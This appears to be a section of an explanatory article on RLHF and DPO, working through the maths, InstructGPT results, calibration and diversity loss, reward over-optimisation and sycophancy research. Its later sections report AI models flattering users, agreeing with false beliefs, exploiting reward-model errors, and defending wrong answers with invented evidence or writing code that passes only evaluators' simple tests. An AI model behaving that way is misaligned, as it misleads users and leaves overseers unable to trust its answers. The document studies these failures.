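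$$P(y_1 \succ y_2\mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, and $r$ is the reward. If "Canberra" has a reward of 1 and "Sydney" has a reward of 0, the formula predicts that people will prefer Canberra 73% of the time. If the gap between the rewards were 2, the prediction would be 88%.

The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the rater's choice. This is another cross-entropy, so the ideal reward model gives each choice a probability equal to how often raters make it. A reward therefore measures how consistently people choose an answer. If every rater found Canberra only slightly better than Sydney, they would all choose Canberra, and the ideal gap between the two rewards would be infinite.

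Raters often disagree. The contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other on about 73% of comparisons. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72% of choices by the raters whose comparisons they had trained on and 70% of choices by other raters. A reward model therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would.

### Reward minus a penalty for drift

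The third step is reinforcement learning. The language model answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. No person needs to judge these answers. Training tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\parallel\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

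where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting model (usually the one from the first step), and β sets the strength of the penalty for moving away from it. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it helps to prevent the model from giving the same high-scoring answer every time.

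The best possible solution has a simple form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The solution $\pi^*$ multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is the best solution because the objective for one prompt equals $\beta\ln Z(x)-\beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\parallel\pi^*)$. Training can't change the first term, and the second is highest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

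In the Australian example, the starting model gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 40%. With rewards of 1 and 0 and β = 0.5, Canberra's factor is e², or about 7.39, and Sydney's is 1. Multiplying each probability by its factor gives 4.43 and 0.4, so Canberra's new probability is 4.43/4.83, or about 92%.

| Model | Probability of Canberra | Average reward | KL divergence from the start | Reward minus penalty |
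|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Ideal solution | 92% | 0.92 | 0.26 | 0.79 |
| Always answers Canberra | 100% | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Always answering Canberra would earn the highest reward, but the penalty would outweigh the extra reward. A weaker penalty moves the ideal solution further from the original model. With β = 2, Canberra would rise only to 71%, and with β = 0.2 it would rise to 99.6%.

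The formula can also be read in terms of odds. The starting model favours Canberra by 1.5 to 1, and the raters favour it by 2.72 to 1. RLHF multiplies the first number by the second raised to the power 1/β. Here 1/β is 2, so the new odds are 1.5 × 2.72², or about 11 to 1.

Truth affects this calculation only through the raters' preferences. If they preferred Sydney by the same margin, the probability of answering Canberra would fall from 60% to 17%. Flattery can also earn a reward if raters prefer it, and a model can learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

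The starting model matters too, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero. With β = 0.5, an answer that starts at one in a million needs a reward 6.9 higher than the other answers' to become as likely as all of them combined. This is one reason researchers debate whether RLHF adds abilities or reveals existing ones.

### The same target without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same solution without training a separate reward model. It uses the formula for the ideal solution in reverse. If a model is the ideal solution for some reward, the gap between two answers' rewards is

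$$r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)=\beta\left(\ln\frac{\pi(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\ln\frac{\pi(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}\right)$$

The term $Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both answers. In the example, Canberra's log-probability rose by 0.42 and Sydney's fell by 1.58. The difference is 2, and multiplying it by 0.5 recovers the reward gap of 1. A language model's probabilities therefore imply a reward for every answer, and DPO puts these implied rewards into the Bradley–Terry loss. Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, with most weight on pairs where the rejected answer has the higher implied reward.

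DPO needs only a fixed set of comparisons, whereas PPO needs new answers from the model throughout training. Lambert estimates that DPO achieves about 80% or more of the final performance at far lower cost, and says it was the dominant method for open models in 2024. He thinks reinforcement learning generally gives better final results, although the evidence is mixed. He notes that much of the feedback in RLHF now comes from AI models instead of people.

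### What changed in InstructGPT

Raters preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, raters preferred InstructGPT in 85% of comparisons, and in 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good answers. Raters who had not produced any of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had.

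The demonstrations account for some of this improvement, but raters preferred InstructGPT to the model trained only on demonstrations in 73% of comparisons, so the later steps helped too. Reinforcement learning for the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation (one petaflop/s-day is a day's work at 10¹⁵ operations per second), less than 2% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3.

Ouyang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3 on the instruction datasets from FLAN and T0. Raters preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN version in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 version in 79%. This is partly because classification and question answering are common in such datasets but made up only about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

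The results for truthfulness were less clear. On tasks such as summarisation, where an answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The paper's introduction says InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but the results section calls the improvement small but significant. The smallest InstructGPT model did slightly worse than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

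RLHF led to a clearer improvement in GPT-4, a later OpenAI model. The base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, but it improved greatly after RLHF, according to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). OpenAI had not checked whether the benchmark's questions appeared in the post-training data.

Some of InstructGPT's mistakes seem to come from what the raters rewarded. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues had told raters to reward humility about uncertain claims, and they suspect that the reward model learned to reward hedging in general. InstructGPT also gave several theories about why people should eat socks after meditating. The researchers attribute this to a lack of training prompts with false premises, which meant the model was rarely trained to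 reject them.

The effect on toxic language also depended on the prompt. InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, but it had no advantage without that instruction. When the prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT produced much more of it than GPT-3 did. This fits the training, in which Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user.

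### The alignment tax

RLHF made the model worse at some tasks, including reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), choosing a sensible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and French-to-English translation. Researchers call such losses an alignment tax. Large losses would give developers a reason not to use RLHF.

Ouyang and colleagues reduced the tax by adding the pretraining objective to the reward:

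$$\text{objective}=\text{reward}-\beta\times\text{KL divergence}+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\text{pretraining text}}\big[\ln\pi(x)\big]$$

The last term is the next-token objective on ordinary text, and γ is its weight. This is multi-task training, in which the next-token loss preserves old abilities while the reward teaches new behaviour. Adding the term reduced the drops in performance on every dataset, and the model surpassed GPT-3 on HellaSwag. It still lagged behind GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD 2.0 and translation. Raters liked its answers about as much as those of the model trained without the term.

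Increasing β worked less well, because it lowered the reward considerably and never fully restored performance on DROP and SQuAD. Using the original GPT-3 as the reference model gave similar results. A likely reason is that the KL penalty measures drift only on the prompts used in reinforcement learning, most of which are unlike a reading test. The pretraining text covers a much wider range of material, so it protects abilities that those prompts rarely require.

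### Why calibration suffers

The next-token loss rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its training text, but the RLHF objective doesn't. In the Australian example, the model ends up giving Canberra a probability of 92%, which matches neither the share of texts that say Canberra (60%) nor the share of raters who prefer it (73%). That probability depends on β, which developers choose for reasons other than matching either share.

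RLHF can make a model overconfident or underconfident. Suppose a base model gives one answer a 60% probability and another 40% on each of ten questions. The first answer is right on six of them, so the model is well calibrated. Suppose also that the raters can't tell which answer is right and favour the first because it sounds more familiar. With the same reward gap and β as before, RLHF raises the first answer's probability to 92% on all ten questions. That answer is still right on only six, so the model has become overconfident.

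If the raters always recognise the right answer, RLHF raises that answer's probability from 60% to 92% on six questions and from 40% to 83% on the other four. The model is now underconfident, because its top answer is right every time but its confidence is never above 92%.

OpenAI measured GPT-4's calibration on part of MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test. It grouped the options by the probability GPT-4 gave them and compared each group's probability with how often those options were correct. The two matched closely for the base model, but significantly less well after post-training. The comparison covers all of GPT-4's post-training, so it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024), a review of the method, describes the same loss of calibration and says RLHF skews the distribution towards answers that were already likely.

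These measurements concern the probabilities inside older models. The hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience are newer but don't measure calibration directly. They vary widely, which suggests that current post-training methods differ greatly in how well they teach a model to act on its uncertainty.

### Why variety shrinks

RLHF also concentrates probability on answers with high rewards. This is the purpose of the training when a question has one right answer, but it can make the model repetitive when many answers would be good, such as when a user asks for a joke.

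Suppose a model tells one of ten jokes, each with a probability of 10%. The reward model scores one joke 0.1 higher than the others, which means a predicted 52.5% chance that raters would choose it over any other joke. The joke's probability rises to 12% with β = 0.5 and to 45% with β = 0.05. If all ten rewards were equal, the ideal solution would keep the original variety at any β. The loss of variety therefore depends on differences between rewards, even small ones or ones caused by noise in the ratings.

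In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to summarise Reddit posts, using a β of 0.05. They also tested existing models trained to follow instructions. Each model answered each of 500 prompts 16 times. The researchers measured how many different word sequences the answers contained, how far apart their embeddings were, and how often they contradicted or implied each other.

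After RLHF, answers to the same prompt were much less varied than after supervised fine-tuning alone. Answers to different prompts also became more alike on some measures, although the effect was smaller. A model can therefore tend towards one style of text whatever the user asks for.

GPT-4, acting as the judge, rated the RLHF models' answers more highly than those of the supervised models, both on familiar kinds of prompt and on new ones, such as news articles for the models trained on Reddit posts. Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between generalisation and variety. RLHF's advantage in generalisation may depend on the training data. *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"* (2026), which does not test RLHF itself, reports that supervised fine-tuning can generalise better than reinforcement learning if developers mix its data carefully and use as many model-generated attempts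 as reinforcement learning would.

### Raters' taste for typical text

Raters may be adding to the problem by preferring familiar text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public dataset in which both answers had the same rating for correctness, and tested whether the more predictable answer had a higher rating for helpfulness. They modelled the reward as

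$$r(x,y)=r_{\text{true}}(x,y)+\alpha\ln\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

plus noise, where α is the strength of the bias. Their estimates were 0.57 with one base model as the measure of typicality and 0.65 with another, both clearly above zero.

Putting this reward into the formula for the ideal solution raises each starting probability to the power γ = 1 + α/β. (This γ is unrelated to the weight on the pretraining loss.) If several answers are equally good, the most typical one gains at the expense of the rest:

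| Exponent γ | Most typical joke | Second joke | Least typical joke |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no bias) | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 2 (α equals β) | 78% | 20% | 2% |
| 5 (α is four times β) | 97% | 3% | 0.01% |

We can't tell from the measured values of α how large γ is in practice, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. The raters may also have had a good reason to prefer the more predictable answer in each pair. Both answers were equally correct, but the more predictable one may have been clearer.

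Zhang and colleagues' own results suggest that preference training causes the smaller part of the loss. They measured the variety of poems from successive versions of the 70-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model, using the distance between the poems' embeddings:

| Version of the model | Variety of its poems |
|---|---|
| Base model | 45.4% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20.8% |
| After DPO | 10.8% |

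About 70% of the drop in variety happened before any preference training. DPO then halved the variety that remained. The base model's score may overstate its useful variety, since an off-topic poem counts as different.

Other work confirms that supervised fine-tuning can narrow a model's answers. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists ten jokes from a model trained with the ordinary cross-entropy loss. Seven are versions of two jokes, one about atoms that "make up everything" and one about a chicken at a séance.

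But this doesn't always happen. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that a model's answers can be either less or more varied than the target data, depending on the model and dataset, and that supervised fine-tuning can correct both errors. According to the paper, however, preference training does reduce variety, and collecting more preferences does not remove the effect. This follows from the formula, because a reward model that perfectly reproduces biased choices is still biased.

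### Getting some of the variety back

A different prompt can recover much of the lost variety. In verbalized sampling, a method from Zhang and colleagues, the user asks a model for several answers and the probability of each. In one test, ordinary prompts for a story beginning "Without a goodbye" produced three openings in which a woman called Elara vanished, leaving her side of the bed cold. With verbalized sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star in the universe and a DJ who collapsed during a set.

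Across several models, the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied. With the Tülu model after DPO, it recovered about two-thirds of the base model's variety, while an ordinary prompt recovered less than a quarter.

Verbalized sampling may not need the probabilities to make answers more varied. When people rated the variety of pairs of jokes from 1 to 4, ordinary prompts scored 1.83, requests for a list of jokes scored 2.93, and verbalized sampling scored 3.01. The gap between list requests and verbalized sampling was larger for poems (2.07 and 2.39) and stories (2.76 and 3.06).

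*No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that verbalized sampling had no consistent benefit over simply asking for many answers. On simple questions with many possible answers, the researchers measured what share of the possibilities each prompt covered in up to 100 answers. The original verbalized sampling prompt covered 77.6% with GPT-4o and 89.3% with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. A plain request for all the answers covered 92.8% with GPT-4o and 92.4% with the Llama model.

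Variety also matters when developers use one model to write training data for another. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash write 1,000 mathematics problems each, then trained three smaller models on them. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks fell from 32.8% to 30.6% when the problems came from ordinary prompts, but rose to 34.3% when the prompts asked for lists of problems and to 37.5% with the best form of verbalized sampling.

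Developers can also change the preference training to make answers more varied. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) surveys methods that keep good but unusual answers in the training data, give them more weight, or add a reward for novelty. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that, compared with standard PPO, its variant of RLHF increased the variety of summaries by 18% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and by 14% in one with 3 billion.

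## When optimising for approval makes answers worse

RLHF trains a model to score well on a reward model, which only estimates what people prefer. This makes high-scoring answers more likely even when the score is wrong, either because the reward model mispredicts the raters' judgments or because it learned the raters' own mistakes. A larger reward model trained on more comparisons makes fewer prediction errors, but it doesn't correct the raters' mistakes.

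### Over-optimising a reward model

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In RLHF, the reward can keep rising after the answers start to get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a model in place of human judges, because measuring this with people would take a very large number of judgements.

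Their stand-in was a reward model from the InstructGPT project with 6 billion parameters, whose "gold" scores they treated as the truth. It picked the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs. The researchers used 90,000 of these choices to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each smaller reward model and tracked both that model's score and the gold score.

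The small reward model's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score closely followed the formula

$$R=d\,(a-b\ln d),\qquad d=\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$$

where *a* and *b* are constants fitted to the data. The starting model has a score of zero. With *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.4, which are invented values, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence from the start | Gold score |
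|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 64 | 1.35 |
| 148 | about 0 |

The score peaks at a divergence of about 20. By a divergence of 148, the model is no better than when it started, even though its reward has risen throughout.

Gao and colleagues found a similar rise and fall with best-of-*n* sampling, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, leaving the language model unchanged. They chose a formula for this method using values of *n* up to 1,000, and the formula still held when they tested it up to 60,000.

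Larger reward models and more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training than a smaller one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

The KL penalty slowed the model's drift, but at any given divergence the gold score was no higher than without it. Its effect was much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

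Random error in the reward can't by itself explain the fall in quality. Suppose each reward is an answer's true quality plus independent noise, and quality and noise follow bell curves of equal width. An answer with a reward 2 points above average is then, on average, 1 point better than average. Quality therefore still rises with reward, but half as fast. A decline requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as the model moves away from the answers the reward model was trained on.

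These results come from GPT-3 models and are now mainly of historical interest. The gold standard was also a reward model, so the experiment doesn't show when people would begin to like the answers less. Later work found the same pattern with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) tested DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted these results too, with half the error of a quadratic curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) analyses the model's drift separately from the amount of preference data, and describes accurate scaling laws as a future goal.

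### Length and confident tone

A long answer often contains more useful information than a short one, so raters have good reason to prefer it. A reward model trained on their preferences can learn to reward length itself. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, cite a study by Singhal and colleagues (2023) in which a model trained on a reward learned from Stack Exchange votes wrote longer answers of lower quality. They also cite evidence that people approve of flawed answers when they are verbose (Kabir and colleagues, 2023) or assertive (Hosking and colleagues, 2023).

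Correcting for length is not enough to prevent over-optimisation. In the 2024 study of DPO and similar methods, quality still fell as the model drifted further, despite such a correction, and the correction may have made this worse. Smaller models relied more heavily on simple features such as length.

The preferred tone depends on the raters. Rewarding humility probably made InstructGPT hedge too much, and rewarding confidence would make a model hedge too little. In either case, the reward depends on the wording of an answer, not on whether the model is likely to be right.

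### What raters prefer when a user is wrong

Sycophancy is agreeing with a user's stated or implied belief rather than answering accurately. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found it in five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer. If a user attributed a famous poem to the wrong poet, the assistants often repeated the error in their analysis, even though they could identify the real author when asked.

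To find out whether human preferences encourage this, the researchers took 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public dataset of comparisons. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or more assertive. A statistical model predicted people's choices from these labels with 71% accuracy, about as well as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, although no single feature changed an answer's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen.

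Researchers collected 266 misconceptions and used them to test the reward model used to train Claude 2. It scored an answer that endorsed the user's misconception above a bare correction in 95% of cases. This comparison favoured the sycophantic answers, because the researchers had selected each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, while the corrections gave no explanation. When the correction explained why the user was wrong, it usually scored higher, but for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

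Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, though less reliably for harder misconceptions. These raters had not written the questions and didn't necessarily share the misconceptions. They also couldn't look anything up, so some were probably persuaded by a good argument for a false claim.

Agreement is only a fault when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, therefore separated valid claims from invalid ones in three sets of human comparisons. A language model did the labelling, and its judgements matched those of human experts about 92% of the time. The table shows how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one, in percentage points:

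| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or personal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers acting as users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF, raters favoured agreement mostly when the user was right. Chatbot Arena voters were a clear exception, favouring agreement even more strongly for invalid claims about morals or relationships. Overall, many pairs were ties. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the simple explanation, that raters generally like flattery and models learn to supply it, is too broad.

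A weak preference for agreement in the training data can have a large effect on the trained model. In the HH-RLHF dataset, leaving out ties, the preferred answer was the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward gap of 0.36. If a reward model added that much to every agreeing answer and the answers were otherwise equal, a model that agreed 40% of the time before training would agree 58% of the time after training with a KL weight of 0.5, and more than 99% of the time with a KL weight of 0.05.

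### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out exactly when RLHF makes a behaviour more common. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Australia and says they think it is Sydney. The starting model agrees 40% of the time and answers Canberra otherwise. The reward model gives the agreeing answer 1 and the correct one 0.5, which means it predicts that raters will prefer agreement 62% of the time. With a KL weight β of 0.5, the ideal solution gives each answer a factor of $e^{r/\beta}$:

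| Answer | Starting probability | Reward | Factor | Probability × factor | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sydney | 40% | 1 | 7.39 | 2.96 | 64% |
| Canberra | 60% | 0.5 | 2.72 | 1.63 | 36% |

The model started out more likely to correct the user than to agree, and training has reversed this.

Let *A* be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it doesn't. In terms of the KL weight β (Shapira and colleagues use the same letter for its inverse), the theorem is

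$$P_{\text{after}}(A=1)-P_{\text{before}}(A=1)=\frac{\operatorname{Cov}\big(A,\;e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z}$$

The covariance is over the starting model's answers, and *Z* is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over them. Since *Z* is positive, agreement increases exactly when it correlates positively with $e^{r/\beta}$ in those answers. The same holds for any other behaviour, such as hedging or writing long answers.

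With two kinds of answer, the covariance is the product of their starting probabilities times the difference between their average factors. In the example, this is 0.4 × 0.6 × (7.39 − 2.72) = 1.12. Dividing by *Z* (4.59) gives a rise of 24 percentage points.

A confident starting model is safer because the product of its starting probabilities is small. If the model initially agreed only 1% of the time, the same rewards would raise this to 2.7%. Pretraining and instruction tuning therefore affect how much damage a bad reward can do.

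When the KL penalty is strong, average rewards are enough to predict the direction of the change. When it is weak, a few very high rewards can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer has a reward of 1, while nine in ten corrections have a reward of 0 and the tenth is excellent, with a reward of 3. Corrections then average 0.3. With β = 2, agreement rises from 40% to 45%. With β = 0.5, it falls to 11%, because each excellent correction has a factor of about 403. A developer who checks only average rewards could therefore predict the wrong direction. Similarly, a few very persuasive sycophantic answers could raise agreement even if corrections had the higher average reward.

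The theorem takes the reward as given. Shapira and colleagues trace it to raters' comparisons between an agreeing answer and a correction, since only these compare the two kinds directly. If the Bradley–Terry formula fits the raters' choices, agreeing answers have a higher average reward than corrections exactly when the average log-odds of raters preferring the agreeing answer in these comparisons are above zero.

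Answers that agree with the user can win most comparisons against corrections and still have a lower average reward. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers each beat a correction 60% of the time, while the other 10% are absurd and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of comparisons overall, but their average reward is 0.09 lower than that of corrections because the absurd answers have very low rewards.

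Shapira and colleagues suggest that raters may favour agreement partly because they share the user's misconception. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, though they didn't test this. In Chatbot Arena, users vote on answers to their own prompts, and the figure for invalid moral and personal claims is high. This is consistent with the suggestion, but the dataset also differs from the others in many other ways.

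### Testing for tilted rewards

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer or challenges the model's answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with three public reward models of about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. The agreeing answers had a higher average reward on roughly 30–40% of prompts. The largest reward model favoured them at least as often as the smallest.

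The figure is less certain than it looks. The researchers produced the two sets of answers by instructing a language model to support the user in one set and to be accurate in the other. The supportive answers may also have been warmer, more confident or longer, and the researchers did not control for length or strength of sentiment. Some prompts were also odd tests of accuracy. In one, the question was "What is your favorite color?" and the user suggested blue.

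They then tested whether the tilt predicts how optimisation changes sycophancy, using best-of-*n* sampling with answers from a different model. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and reduced it on the others. This supports the theory, but the result was likely as long as the tilt carried over from one model's answers to another's, because the same reward model was used to measure the tilt and choose the answers. A version of the second model trained with PPO was also more sycophantic than the supervised version.

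The proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that agrees with a false belief. The smallest penalty that prevents an increase in agreement is

$$\lambda=\max\left(0,\;\beta\ln\frac{m_1}{m_0}\right)$$

where $m_1$ is the average factor for agreeing answers and $m_0$ the average for corrections. In the Australian example, λ is 0.5 × ln(7.39/2.72) = 0.5. This lowers Sydney's reward to 0.5, the same as Canberra's, so agreement stays at 40%. Among all the solutions that prevent an increase, this one is closest to the result of ordinary RLHF.

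The penalty doesn't remove sycophancy the model already had, so the user in the example would still hear "Sydney" four times in ten. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take too much computation, so developers would have to use one value for all prompts with a false belief. They would need software to identify those prompts and to detect agreement, which people can express by leaving things out. The model could then learn to exploit the detector's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not train a model with their penalty, but they cite work by Papadatos and Freedman (2024) in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy under best-of-*n* sampling.

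### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Late on 27 April, the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. The next day it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

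The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Giving user ratings more weight in the total reward can make it favour agreeing with a user over correcting them, even if the individual scores stay the same. Suppose the main reward scores a correction 0.4 higher than an agreeing answer, while user ratings score the agreeing answer 0.6 higher. If the main reward has 80% of the weight and user ratings have 20%, the correction leads by 0.2. If the two have equal weight, the agreeing answer leads by 0.1.

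OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't catch the problem. The automated test results looked good, but none of the tests used to approve releases measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the positive signals from users. The trial relied partly on the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to revealing a flaw in them.

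OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter statement about the rollback, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The longer account adds that OpenAI would test for sycophancy during its release process and let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even if user trials went well.

This ChatGPT update is the best-known case of sycophancy in a deployed model, but the evidence for its exact cause is weak. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment and gave no results for the update without the thumbs-based reward. It also said that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes makes sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect.

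### Sycophancy in newer models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured the effect of such personal information on 14 models, including Claude 4.6 Opus, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote 3,298 messages, each in the voice of an invented user, to try to get the models to agree inappropriately. When the models had no information about the user, they did so in 0.18% to 47.88% of cases.

Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user before the message raised the rate in every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, an older and smaller model. Someone else's profile had little effect, so the extra text was not the cause. The increase was smaller when a long conversation came between the profile and the message.

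The models also agreed more with people who seemed unwilling to hear criticism. Without a profile, the average rate was 34% for these users and 14% for those who seemed open to disagreement. Users least likely to question their own beliefs may therefore get the least correction.

These figures don't measure how often sycophancy occurs in ordinary use, because they come from invented users and messages meant to provoke it. They also don't cover the newest models of autumn 2026. But the rates vary widely between models whose developers all use some form of preference training, which suggests that high rates of sycophancy are avoidable.

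Replacing human raters with an AI judge doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write grading rules for values such as supportiveness and social harmony, without mentioning sycophancy. The rules for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained copies of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using a judge that followed either these rules or rules favouring the opposite value.

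After 1,000 steps, the models trained to show the values agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for those trained on the opposites. The gap was 0.3 percentage points after 10 steps and grew throughout training. The researchers picked these 20 values because they were likely to produce this effect. Among 20 randomly chosen values, some increased sycophancy and others reduced it. The experiment shows that well-meant grading rules can reward sycophancy, but it doesn't measure how often this happens in practice.

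### Wrong answers that are more convincing

Raters can also reward a wrong answer because they don't notice the error. Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF teaches models to exploit this, using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, and human evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. In the second, a DeepSeek model of similar size wrote a program, and evaluators had ten minutes to test it.

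For the passages, the researchers trained one version of the model on a reward learned from judgements of similar arguments, and another on a general reward learned from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements to learn a reward for programming, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests for each problem. They chose this reward because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests. It matched evaluators' judgements almost as well as the evaluators matched each other.

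| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers that evaluators accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passages, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | Up 18.3 points |

Evaluators approved more answers after RLHF, but the share of correct answers barely changed. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators' judgements became less accurate than a coin toss. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF, so changes in the model's accuracy don't affect it.

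The models had learned to defend wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and consistent but false arguments. Their programs passed the evaluators' tests but failed on harder inputs, and were more difficult to read. The training included no instruction to deceive, but it made these kinds of arguments and programs more common because they earned a higher reward.

These were small models from 2023, and the programming result depends on a reward the researchers designed to imitate hurried evaluators. The short time limits also made errors easier to miss, though many real users spend less than three minutes checking an answer. The results cast doubt on user approval as a measure of progress, because approval rose in all three experiments while accuracy barely improved.

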